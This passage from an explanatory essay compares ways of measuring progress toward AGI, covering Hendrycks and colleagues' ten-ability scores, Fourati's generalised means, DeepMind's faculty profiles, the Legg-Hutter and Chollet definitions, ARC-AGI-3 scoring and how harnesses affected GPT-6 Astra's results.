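Hendrycks and colleagues scored two OpenAI models, giving GPT-4 27 per cent and GPT-5 57 per cent. Each ability carries ten points.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | culture (1) |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | none |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | none |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | finding rules (2), adapting to changed rules (1) |
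| Working memory | 2 | 4 | sound (2), vision (3), linking the senses (1) |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | everything (10) |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | invented answers (4), fluency (2) |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | perception (2), generation (1), reasoning (2), scanning (1) |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | speech sounds (1), voice (1), rhythm (1), music (1) |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | seven of the ten timed tasks (7) |
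| **Total** | **27** | **57** | |

GPT-5 has a jagged profile, very strong in some abilities and very weak in others. The first three rows, where training on huge amounts of text helps most, supply 29 of its 57 points. GPT-4 scored nothing in vision and hearing because, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, it could not process images or sound. Ten of the thirty points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4 come from those two abilities, and so reflect new kinds of input and output.

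A system can score zero on a task it can partly do. GPT-5 scored zero for visual reasoning, but a system earns the two points only if it scores more than 80 per cent on each of the five benchmarks in the specification. A system with 79 per cent on one of them and 95 on the rest would also score zero. Similarly, in perception a system earns two points for proficiency at one of five tasks and four points for all five, with no score in between.

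The zero for long-term memory storage is more informative, because GPT-5 failed all three parts of that test. Developers often work around this by giving the model long documents to reread every time. Hendrycks and colleagues call this and similar workarounds "capability contortions", and they consider storage perhaps the biggest obstacle to AGI.

These results date from 2025, and developers have released much stronger models since. In August 2026 the website for *A Definition of AGI* still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the table is a poor guide to what the best systems can do now. In 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100 per cent was unlikely within a year.

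Adam Khoja, one of the 33, co-wrote *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), which argues that the rest of the way would mostly take ordinary research and engineering. The essay gives a 50 per cent chance of a score of at least 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80 per cent chance by the end of 2030, though the opinions are Khoja's and not those of the whole group. A system could score 95 and still have only half the points for memory storage.

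### What the average hides

GPT-5's total is the arithmetic mean of its ten scores, so ten points for mathematics can make up for none in memory. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, doesn't allow that:

$$(0.9 \times 1 \times 1 \times 0.7 \times 0.4 \times 0 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 \times 0.6 \times 0.3)^{1/10} = 0.$$

The geometric mean of all ten abilities is zero only because the score for memory storage is zero. The geometric mean of the other nine is 58 per cent, not far below their arithmetic mean of 63 per cent.

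Fourati objects to the arithmetic mean for this reason. He thinks that general intelligence requires adequate ability everywhere, because abilities depend on one another and a complex system can do no better than its weakest essential part. He uses the generalised mean, a formula with an adjustable exponent $p$:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p},$$

where $s_1, \dots, s_n$ are the ability scores on a scale from 0 to 1. Setting $p = 1$ gives the arithmetic mean. As $p$ approaches 0 the formula approaches the geometric mean, $p = -1$ gives the harmonic mean, and as $p$ falls towards minus infinity only the lowest score counts. A system with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 on two abilities would have an arithmetic mean of 0.5, a geometric mean of 0.3 and a harmonic mean of 0.18.

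Nobody knows the right value of $p$, so Fourati averages over a range of them. His coherence-based score is

$$\frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} M_p \, dp.$$

He applied it to the published scores, using an earlier total of 58 per cent for GPT-5.

| Model | $p=1$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=0$ | $p=-0.5$ | $p=-1$ | Coherence-based score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

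GPT-5's score at $p = 0$ should be zero, as worked out above, but it comes out at 16 per cent because Fourati replaces every zero with one in a million to keep the formula from breaking down. With the final scores, that floor gives a geometric mean of 15 per cent. A floor of one in a thousand would have given 31 per cent, and one in a billion 8 per cent, so the result depends mostly on the choice of floor. The coherence-based score is much less sensitive to the floor, and with a true zero it would be about 22 per cent instead of 24.

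Fourati offers some outside support for his measure. It gives GPT-5 a score of 24 per cent, which is closer than 58 per cent to the model's results on ARC-AGI-2, a hard set of abstract puzzles, where versions of it scored 10 and 18 per cent. It gives GPT-4 a score of 7 per cent, close to the model's 6 per cent on a hard collection of reasoning tasks. This evidence is weak because it covers only two models and because a share of puzzles solved is not on the same scale as an average of ten abilities. Harder puzzles would have lowered the share solved without changing the average.

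The measure also underrates some people. A deaf adult who uses sign language could score zero for auditory processing. Even with perfect scores for the other nine abilities, they would get a coherence-based score of about 36 per cent, yet nobody would say that they lack general intelligence. Whether a missing ability seriously limits general intelligence depends on which ability it is and whether others can compensate for it, and no value of $p$ accounts for either.

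Fourati's criticism applies to the progress score more than to the definition. An arithmetic mean can reach 100 per cent only if every ability does, and then all the other means are 100 per cent too. So under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, a system can't qualify as an AGI by making up for poor memory with strong mathematics. Strong abilities can offset weak ones only in scores below 100 per cent, but every existing system scores in that range, and journalists repeat those scores.

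A jump in one weak ability can raise the geometric mean of a system's scores far more than the arithmetic mean. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that is identical except for a score of 30 per cent on memory storage. Its arithmetic mean would rise from 57 to 60 per cent, while its geometric mean would rise from 0 to 54 per cent. The geometric mean would make this change look like most of the progress needed to reach AGI, though the system would still forget most of what it was taught.

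Hendrycks and colleagues similarly warn that a system could score 90 per cent overall with zero for memory storage, and would then have a kind of amnesia that severely limited it. They recommend reporting the whole profile as well as the total, and grant that equal weights are only one reasonable choice. If memory storage counted for 20 per cent and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would have scored 51 per cent.

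### DeepMind's ten faculties

DeepMind's scheme, set out in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), gives a profile of abilities but no total score. It draws on cognitive science and neuroscience as well as mental testing. Morris and Legg are co-authors, and the scheme is partly meant to supply the tests that their earlier levels lacked.

Eight of the ten faculties on the list are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Executive functions cover planning, holding back an unhelpful response and switching between ways of thinking. The other two faculties, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of the others. Burnell and colleagues hypothesize that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten will fail at some real-world tasks that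 most people can do.

Testing would proceed in three stages:

1. Testers give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, vary in format and difficulty, and undergo an independent audit.
2. A large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and the same tools.
3. Testers work out what percentage of those people the system outperforms on each faculty, and plot the ten results as a profile.

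The people in the second stage would be a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier schemes, including that of Hendrycks and colleagues, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance, and this sample addresses that weakness. Pass marks taken from a dozen different exams and benchmarks are not equivalent to results from one group of people taking one test.

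Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the median on all ten faculties would match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but not of all ten together. Suppose the system scores exactly at the median on every faculty. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would score at or below the system's level on all ten. If scores follow a normal curve and every pair of faculties correlates at 0.5, the figure is one in eleven.

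By the same reasoning, only about one person in eleven would be above the median on all ten faculties. Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the median on even one faculty "shows significant cognitive weaknesses", a description that would also fit the other ten people. The problem largely disappears for their highest example, a system at the 99th percentile on every faculty, which would match at least 90 per cent of people on all ten however the faculties correlate.

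The example profiles in the paper belong to imaginary systems. Burnell and colleagues don't think existing benchmarks are good enough to produce real profiles, partly because many are public and few cover metacognition, attention, learning or social cognition. To fill the gaps, Google DeepMind ran a contest on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced it in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, offering $200,000 in prizes for new tests of those four faculties and of executive functions. Entries were open from 17 March to 16 April, with results due on 1 June.

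The contest asked for tests rather than a verdict on any system. One entrant submitted the Optimizer Benchmark to the executive functions track. In *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), the entrant describes the contest's premise as a worry that ordinary benchmarks mix up recall with reasoning. Even an excellent entry would supply only part of the first stage, and someone would still have to recruit and test the representative sample.

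### Does a human test measure the same thing in a machine?

A person's score on Raven's matrices predicts a good deal about how they will do on other mental tests, which is the main reason psychologists value it. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that this correlation "does not necessarily hold for AI systems". A developer could train a model on millions of similar puzzles and raise its score without improving anything else. The test would then no longer be a valid measure of the model's general reasoning.

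"A Definition of AGI" infers as little as possible from any one test. It uses Raven's matrices to measure only the ability to find abstract rules, not overall intelligence, and it tests memory, vision and the other abilities directly. It weights all ten abilities equally because it is unclear which matter most in a machine. This approach avoids the worst mistake, which is to treat a high score on one test as proof of general intelligence. Critics of such testing point out that GPT-4 could score above 100, the human average, on an IQ test in 2023, but the same model scored only 27 per cent on this battery.

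The reply works less well within each of the ten abilities, because tasks were also grouped by how they correlate in people. GPT-5 earned every point for recognising speech and none for rhythm or musical judgement, yet all three count as auditory processing. In working memory it got full marks for text and none for sound. Of the ten speed tasks, it passed reading, writing and arithmetic and failed the rest. In these cases GPT-5 mostly did well on language tasks and poorly on others, but CHC theory doesn't group tasks that way. One model can't establish how abilities correlate, but "40 per cent for working memory" may be an average of abilities that are largely unrelated in GPT-5.

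Researchers could look for the factors that fit machines by testing many models and analysing the correlations between their scores. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, by Ilić and Gignac and by Ren and colleagues, which found that AI systems' capabilities rise strongly with the computing power used to train them. Abilities that all rise with computing power will also correlate with one another, so machines may have something like a $g$ factor. It would probably reflect the amount of computing power used in training, which has no obvious human equivalent. The method would also miss memory storage if every model in the sample scored zero on it, because scores that don't vary can't correlate with other scores.

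Sometimes the same task involves different things for people and models. Hendrycks and colleagues include reaction time in their speed score, but a model could react faster if it ran on faster chips. Burnell and colleagues leave speed off their list of faculties because it depends partly on hardware and the network, though they would still measure it. When reading, people have to pick out letters and words by eye, whereas language models usually receive text directly, already broken into chunks. This makes some things easier for the model and others, such as spelling, harder. Burnell and colleagues suggest that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who sees it on the page.

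They also think it likely that some parts of human cognition don't matter for machines and that machines will have abilities people lack, so they call their list a starting point. But a list of human abilities is easier to defend if the question is only whether a machine can do what people can. In that case a failure is usually more informative than a success. If a system can't repeat a limerick after two days, it lacks something people have, whatever else that ability correlates with. If it can, a tester learns less than from a person's success, and should check other kinds of memory before calling the system's memory good.

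One way to test whether the scores mean anything more is to check what they predict. If a metacognition test works, for instance, then among systems with similar other scores, those that do badly on it should be the ones that guess instead of asking the user when the evidence in an OSWorld 2.0 task conflicts. Burnell and colleagues expect such links, for example that systems that plan poorly will struggle with long jobs, but say that researchers still need to demonstrate them.

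## Should the measure be how a system handles problems it has never met?

Once developers know what is in a list of tasks or a test of separate abilities, they can train a system to do well on it. One response is to measure how a system copes with something new instead of what it can already do. Psychologists draw a similar distinction in people. Raymond Cattell called the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems fluid intelligence, and the knowledge and skills a person has built up crystallised intelligence. An adolescent may be as good as an adult at unfamiliar problems and still know far less.

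### Success in every possible environment

The mathematical definition that Shane Legg later gave up in favour of a human standard takes this idea about as far as it can go. After comparing psychologists' definitions, Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, concluded that intelligence measures an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, and an environment is whatever it acts on. The two take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. Nobody tells the agent what the goal is, so it has to find out which actions bring rewards. Its universal intelligence is

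$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi.$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent and $\mu$ is one environment. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$. $K(\mu)$, the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so simpler environments count for more.

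Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits these numbers and gives 58 next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the wide range of environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. Some weighting is unavoidable because infinitely many environments can't all count equally, but that doesn't justify basing the weights on simplicity.

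Two of Legg and Hutter's own examples are small enough to work through. In the switching game, the agent chooses "up" or "down", and on turn $k$ it earns $2^{-k}$ if its choice differs from the one before. In the slide game, it can rest at the bottom of a playground slide and earn $2^{-k-4}$, or climb and earn nothing. After climbing, it slides down on the next turn whatever it does, and earns $2^{-k}$. Suppose that agent A always switches in the first game but only ever rests in the slide game, while agent B never switches but climbs whenever it can. If we count turns from the agent's first action, their total rewards are:

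| | Switching game | Slide game |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1/2 | 1/32 + 1/64 + … = 1/16 |
| Agent B | 0 | 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 1/3 |

Now pretend that these are the only environments, and that the shortest programs for them are 5 and 7 bits long (real ones would be longer). Then

$$\Upsilon(A) = \frac{1}{32}\cdot\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{128}\cdot\frac{1}{16} \approx 0.0161, \qquad \Upsilon(B) = \frac{1}{128}\cdot\frac{1}{3} \approx 0.0026.$$

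Agent A scores about six times as high as B. But these lengths depend on the choice of reference machine. If another machine needed 7 bits for the switching game and 5 for the slide, A would score 0.0059 and B 0.0104, reversing the ranking. Legg and Hutter expect the choice between simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents, though they admit they have no elegant solution.

The example also shows why the definition needs so many environments. A program that alternates between two buttons forever, starting with "up" in one game and "climb" in the other, gets the maximum in both, even though it ignores the rewards and learns nothing. Only a much wider range of environments would reveal this.

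Nobody can calculate $\Upsilon$ for a real system. Proving that a program is the shortest one for an environment requires ruling out every shorter program, and no general method can tell which of those will eventually stop. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a calculation can approach the true value, but nobody can confirm that it has reached it. The measure also sums over infinitely many environments, so any practical test would have to use a sample.

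The definition still ranks some simple systems sensibly. The chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can only play chess. A basic program that records which action earned the most reward after each observation would score higher, since it can learn a little in almost any environment. Legg and Hutter were less sure how people would score, because much of the human brain specialises in handling information from the human senses, and they wondered whether some learning algorithms might score higher.

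### Buying skill

Chollet, then at Google, thinks a measure of intelligence has to refer to human concerns. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he compares intelligence with physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb mountains but would be no use on the surface of Venus. People's mental abilities are limited in a similar way. People are good at finding a short route through a handful of points but very poor at finding the longest one. He therefore uses "general" to mean able to adapt across the range of tasks that people deal with.

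He mainly objects to measuring skill at all, because developers can raise it as much as they like by building in knowledge of the task or adding training data. A program could store a good move for every situation it has seen and, in a new one, copy the move for the closest match. With enough examples it could play any video game well, though it would have almost no ability to generalise. OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the game Dota 2, trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. Within days of its public release, players who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably.

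Skill is better evidence of intelligence in people than in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have used some more general ability to learn it. A machine may have acquired the same skill without that ability.

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. His formula for the case where "good enough" skill is the goal is

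$$I = \operatorname*{Avg}_{T}\left[\omega_T\, \theta_T \sum_{C} P_C\, \frac{GD}{P + E}\right].$$

The formula averages over the tasks $T$ within a chosen scope. For each task, $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and $\omega_T$ is how much we value reaching that level. $C$ is a course of training that gets the system to the required level, and $P_C$ is the probability of that course. $P$ is the share of the solution that the system had at the start, and $E$ is the relevant new information it received during training, measured on the same scale. $GD$, generalisation difficulty, is the share of the solution that neither the system's starting knowledge nor the simplest program that fits the training examples would supply.

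Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6, and both start with 0.1 of the solution. One needs 0.3 of experience and the other 0.7. Dividing the difficulty by the sum of starting knowledge and experience gives $0.6/0.4 = 1.5$ for the first and $0.6/0.8 = 0.75$ for the second, so the system that needs less experience scores twice as high.

The formula also gives almost no credit for skill when engineers write the solution into the system or the training covers practically every situation. In either case nothing remains to generalise, so $GD$ falls to about zero. However, Chollet measures $GD$, $P$ and $E$ by the lengths of shortest programs, so his formula is no more computable than Legg and Hutter's. Somebody also has to choose the scope and the values $\omega_T$, which he says are subjective, so the dispute over which tasks matter remains.

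One objection is that intelligence involves more than learning. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a discussion of Chollet's paper in dialogue form, accepts efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence reduces to it. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) makes a related point about its own measure of learning efficiency, since a system that has stopped learning scores zero for that period even though its intelligence isn't zero. A retired judge who never learned another subject could still reason well about cases. Chollet claims only that his definition is useful for research, not that it is the one true definition, so the objection doesn't defeat his proposal. But it does mean that a low score for learning alone doesn't show that a system lacks intelligence.

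### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, builds tests on this idea. It counts a system as an AGI if the system can learn every skill that people can, "as efficiently as a human can". *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the foundation's latest test, a set of 135 original games that follows two sets of static puzzles. The foundation publishes 25 of the games and reserves the other 110, which are harder and work differently, for testing.

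Each game has several levels, played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. On each turn the player presses a key, undoes a move or clicks a cell, and nothing changes until the player acts. Nobody explains the controls or how to win. In one game, players have to discover that one key turns a bucket, that another dips it in paint, and that the goal is to copy a pattern shown in the corner. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

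The designers assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, which people may have from birth or develop very early. It covers the persistence of objects, basic geometry, simple physics such as gravity and bouncing, and the idea that some things pursue goals. The games contain no letters, numbers or pictures of familiar things such as keys, and green doesn't mean "go". The designers also check that the games differ enough from one another. Two games are probably too similar if a single program could solve both and be at most half as long as two separate solutions combined.

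To set a human baseline, the ARC Prize Foundation paid 486 members of the public to try candidate games at a centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and it qualified only if at least two of them finished every level. The foundation often says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, which means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person could solve them all. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it (or the higher of the middle two if their number is even). It excludes anyone who got stuck, so it describes a typical successful player rather than a typical member of the public.

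### Scoring a level

If the baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the AI completes it in $a$, its score is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right).$$

An unfinished level scores zero. The technical paper's text gives the maximum score as 115 per cent, and *VISTA* (2026), which uses the official scorer, squares before applying the cap. The formula printed in the technical paper applies the cap before squaring, which would allow a score of 132 per cent.

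On a level with a baseline of 10 actions, an AI that also needs 10 scores 100 per cent, and one that needs 20 scores $(10/20)^2$, or 25 per cent. One that needs 100 would score 1 per cent, but in official tests the foundation stops a run at five times the baseline, here 50 actions. Scores are capped at 115 per cent, so an AI that finishes in 5 actions gets that instead of 400 per cent. Restarting a level counts as an action, as *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) notes, but the model's private reasoning doesn't.

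The score for a game is a weighted average in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice, and so on. It can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. In a game with five levels, an AI that matches the baseline on the first three and fails the rest gets $(1+2+3)/15$, or 40 per cent. An AI that finishes all five but takes twice as many actions as people gets only 25 per cent. This ranking makes sense if the aim is to measure efficiency, but a reader could easily mistake the total for the share of games solved.

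The foundation uses the number of actions as a proxy for time, computing power, data and risk. But a system can take few actions and still be expensive to run, as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra showed in September 2026. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model's best score was 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on the harness. At its maximum effort setting, in the more favourable harness, it used fewer actions than the baseline on 96 per cent of levels. That run cost $17,332, or about $315 for each of the 55 games in the set. Human testers cost about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

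Counting actions also leaves out most of what a system knew beforehand. Chollet's formula divides by prior knowledge as well as experience, but the test measures only experience within the game. The test relies on its games being new to keep prior knowledge from helping. In 2019 he wrote that nobody should use such a test on AI systems with more extensive prior knowledge than it assumes. Large language models, which train on a vast amount of human writing, clearly have more than core knowledge, as do the adult testers.

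ARC Prize had expected that efficiency would still separate people from machines once machines could finish the games. But it found that the best models, once they understood how a game worked, generally finished it in about as many actions as people did. The difficult part therefore seems to be working out the rules, and counting the moves afterwards does less to distinguish people from machines than the foundation had hoped.

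ARC Prize itself says that the games don't capture the complexity of the real world. They are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result. A player can therefore establish a rule with one well-chosen experiment, which someone learning to sell insurance can't rely on doing. The games also have fixed, closed-ended goals. A player has to discover the goal, but never has to decide which of several goals is worth pursuing or when the work is good enough. For these reasons the foundation did not claim that Astra was AGI, and it had said when it launched the test that a top score would not prove that a system was.

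### From new games to new fields

Cross-domain generalisation means using what you learned in one field to succeed in another, or on unfamiliar kinds of problems. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can handle unfamiliar games, but a system that can do so may not be able to handle an unfamiliar profession. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that tests of this family may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. This problem may be worse because the foundation designs its tests to be "easy for humans, hard for AI" (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). A test built around a known weakness can show when that weakness has gone, but it isn't a fair sample of everything people can learn.

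Chollet admitted in 2019 that nobody had established the validity of the original puzzles. He defended them by arguing that people's results on similar intelligence tests predict success across many other mental tasks. He called his claims about what solving the puzzles would mean for machines "highly speculative". As with Raven's matrices, a correlation found in people may not hold for AI.

Before Astra, the best models were bad at applying what they knew to the games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 runs by two models that had scored below 1 per cent on the private games. The models kept mistaking new games for old ones, such as Tetris, Frogger or Breakout, because something on the screen looked similar, and then wasted moves on rules that didn't apply. In one run, Opus 4.7 won the first level in 37 actions while misunderstanding what a click did.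 The second level depended on what a click really did, and the model never recovered. So a system can solve a new problem without learning anything it can use on the next one.

Some of the difficulty may have come from how the games look. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote five of the public games as short strings of text, keeping the logic as close as possible. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4 per cent on the official test, cleared every level of all five, and people no longer had a clear advantage in the number of steps. The comparison is rough, because the official games are harder, the official score depends on efficiency, and some of the spatial logic could not be carried over into text. Even so, the result suggests that the model could work out hidden rules much better than its official score implied, at least in text.

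The ARC-AGI-3 paper, however, argues that perception of the grid was not what limited the models. It cites a specially built harness that raised Opus 4.6 from zero to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game. But that harness let the model run code to search and transform its record of the game, which may have helped it to see the grid as well as to reason about it. On another game the model scored zero with or without the harness. Whichever explanation is right, changing the presentation shouldn't matter this much to a system that has grasped the underlying problem.

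The foundation also has a broader explanation for uneven ability across fields. Writing before Astra, it argued that reasoning models do well where their training covers the subject thoroughly and software can check the answers exactly, as in programming. It says people's ability to reason, by contrast, is not tied to their knowledge of the field. That overstates the difference, since a good chess player with no medical training won't reason very well about a diagnosis. But a person can usually start learning medicine from a textbook and a teacher, without thousands of problems that a program can mark.

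Astra's success on the private games counts against the strongest version of this explanation, unless OpenAI had trained it on many similar games. Outsiders can't tell from a score whether it had, and keeping the games private doesn't rule it out. The foundation suspects something similar happened with its earlier puzzles. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the puzzles' standard numbering of colours in its reasoning, though the prompt mentioned neither the test nor the numbering. Developers can also have a model invent puzzles in the same style, perhaps millions of them, solve them and train on the solutions. A high score would then again reflect skill gained through training, this time on a whole family of problems.

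Doing well at the games also doesn't guarantee good results elsewhere. Astra needed fewer actions than most successful players, but it still failed most of the financial modelling tasks in MBABench 2.0. Most people who are good at unfamiliar games couldn't build a financial model either, unless they were trained. A fairer test of transfer would compare how much training they and Astra each needed.

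Chollet suggested a way to measure this for games. An independent tester would take a system trained on one game and give it several related games that its developers had never seen, each different enough that the old strategy would fail. A system trained on Dota 2, for instance, might have to learn League of Legends. The score would depend on how much practice the system needed to become good at each new game, averaged over many starting games. Testers could do the same with professions. They could teach a system that already handles company accounts to prepare tax returns under an invented tax code, then compare the number of corrections it needs with the number a qualified accountant needs when learning the same code.

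## Do tools, notes and self-correction count towards a system's intelligence?

A person playing an unfamiliar game can usually remember what they were thinking a minute ago, but a language model can do this only if its harness, the software around it, includes its earlier thinking in its input. On the games in ARC-AGI-3, which come without instructions, including that thinking raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by at least 35 percentage points.

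### One model in two harnesses

ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses and at six settings of reasoning effort, which control how much the model thinks before it acts. The standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and with it Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the record of a long game.

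| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
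| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

Astra did almost equally well at every effort setting with the adapter, which preserved its reasoning. In the standard harness its score depended heavily on effort, though it did worse at low effort than at none. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter at no reasoning effort than in the standard harness at maximum effort. The adapter runs were also cheaper, probably because a model that loses its reasoning has to work out much of the game again on every move.

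ARC Prize found Astra's notes unusually precise. They recorded objects, rules and plans in a shorthand that Astra made up for the games. One note, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", began a list of changes to two moving parts. But even good notes leave things out, because the writer has to guess what will matter later. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should manage with notes anyway. That is defensible, since nurses and engineers hand over to the next shift in much the same way, but relying on notes means the games test note-taking as well as learning.

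Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent that OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored in the standard harness. TNW, which had made this comparison itself, says the like-for-like figures are 62.7 per cent for Astra and 7.8 per cent for Sol.

### What Sol lost between moves

Before Astra came out, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) attributed Sol's low score to two features of the standard harness. The harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, leaving only a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages, so Sol began to lose the record of its moves as well.

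OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old material instead of losing it. On the public games, the two changes together raised Sol's score from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent and cut its output to about a sixth. OpenAI estimates from the official records that the average human tester scored 48 per cent.

OpenAI ran the experiment itself and had an interest in the result, but the model and the games were the same in both conditions, so the harness most likely explains the large rise. The result doesn't establish that Sol was better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, because Opus 5's score comes from the private games, which are harder. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* suggests otherwise by comparing Sol's 38.3 per cent with Opus 5's 30.2 per cent.

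ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. But The Decoder reports that Chollet accepted part of OpenAI's argument. He would rule out any harness that was built to solve the benchmark or that contains knowledge of its format. He would allow general settings that are available to every customer and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3. He accepts that companies might then use different settings, as long as they report them and the cost. ARC Prize now plans to publish results from both harnesses.

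Chollet's rule keeps testers from crediting a model with its engineers' intelligence. TNW reports that Nvidia built a harness in which Opus 5 cleared every level of ARC-AGI-3. Judging how much of that Opus 5 did would require examining what Nvidia put into the harness.

### Software that Astra wrote for itself

In a separate run, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own code. The harness, from *PRO-LONG* (2026), adds a searchable log of the game to a simple coding agent. Astra wrote new programs for each game, including some to read the board and some to search for good moves. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program for finding its way, then added one for combat and one for guards on patrol. A fourth program compared its predictions with what happened on the board.

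Astra wasn't given a maze solver, so it seems fair to credit it for writing one. Comparing Astra with people is harder to defend, because ARC Prize's human testers had no code interpreter or even a scratch pad. For that reason, the foundation treats this run as the combined performance of the model and its tools. A programmer with the same tools might well have written a maze solver too.

### Covering a weakness or extending a mind

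Hendrycks and colleagues explain that one might not want to count such aids because a system can use one of its strengths to make up for a serious weakness, which they call a capability contortion. Testers who see only the result may miss the weakness. For example, a system without lasting memory may reread long documents instead. Rereading takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and doesn't work for jobs that require weeks of accumulated experience.

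Hendrycks and colleagues argue that search engines can hide two weaknesses in a model. The model may look up a fact because it can't reliably recall what it learned in training. It may also have no lasting memory of its own experience, such as what a particular client asked for last month, and retrieving facts from a database doesn't give it one. They warn that workarounds like these create a "brittle illusion of general capability". They are open to added parts in principle, and suggest that a memory system might be a module that keeps adjusting the model to take in new experience.

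The best-known argument on the other side is about people. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he needs to know in a notebook. To visit a museum, he looks up the address, while Inga remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto knew where the museum was before he opened the notebook, just as Inga did before she thought about it, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. To count as memory in this way, the notebook has to be something he always carries, can consult easily and trusts, which rules out a library he visits once a year.

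The standard harness puts Astra in roughly Otto's position. If the notebook is part of Otto's memory, Astra's notes and preserved reasoning could be part of Astra's, provided they are available wherever it is used. Chollet's rule draws a similar line for a different reason. Under it, the model can keep general features from job to job if every customer can use them, but it can't keep a harness built for one test.

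Critics of Clark and Chalmers reply that relying on something doesn't make it part of your mind. People who want to measure AGI don't have to settle that, because much of the disagreement over aids is about how well they work. If notes only mask a weak memory, they should start to fail as a job gets longer, when they contradict one another or the system no longer knows which to look up. If they work as a memory, the system should be able to keep going for about as long as a person could. Testers could repeat Hendrycks and colleagues' 48-hour memory test with notes allowed, then extend the delay to several weeks. A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 can't settle the question, because its games are too short.

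### Giving people the same conditions

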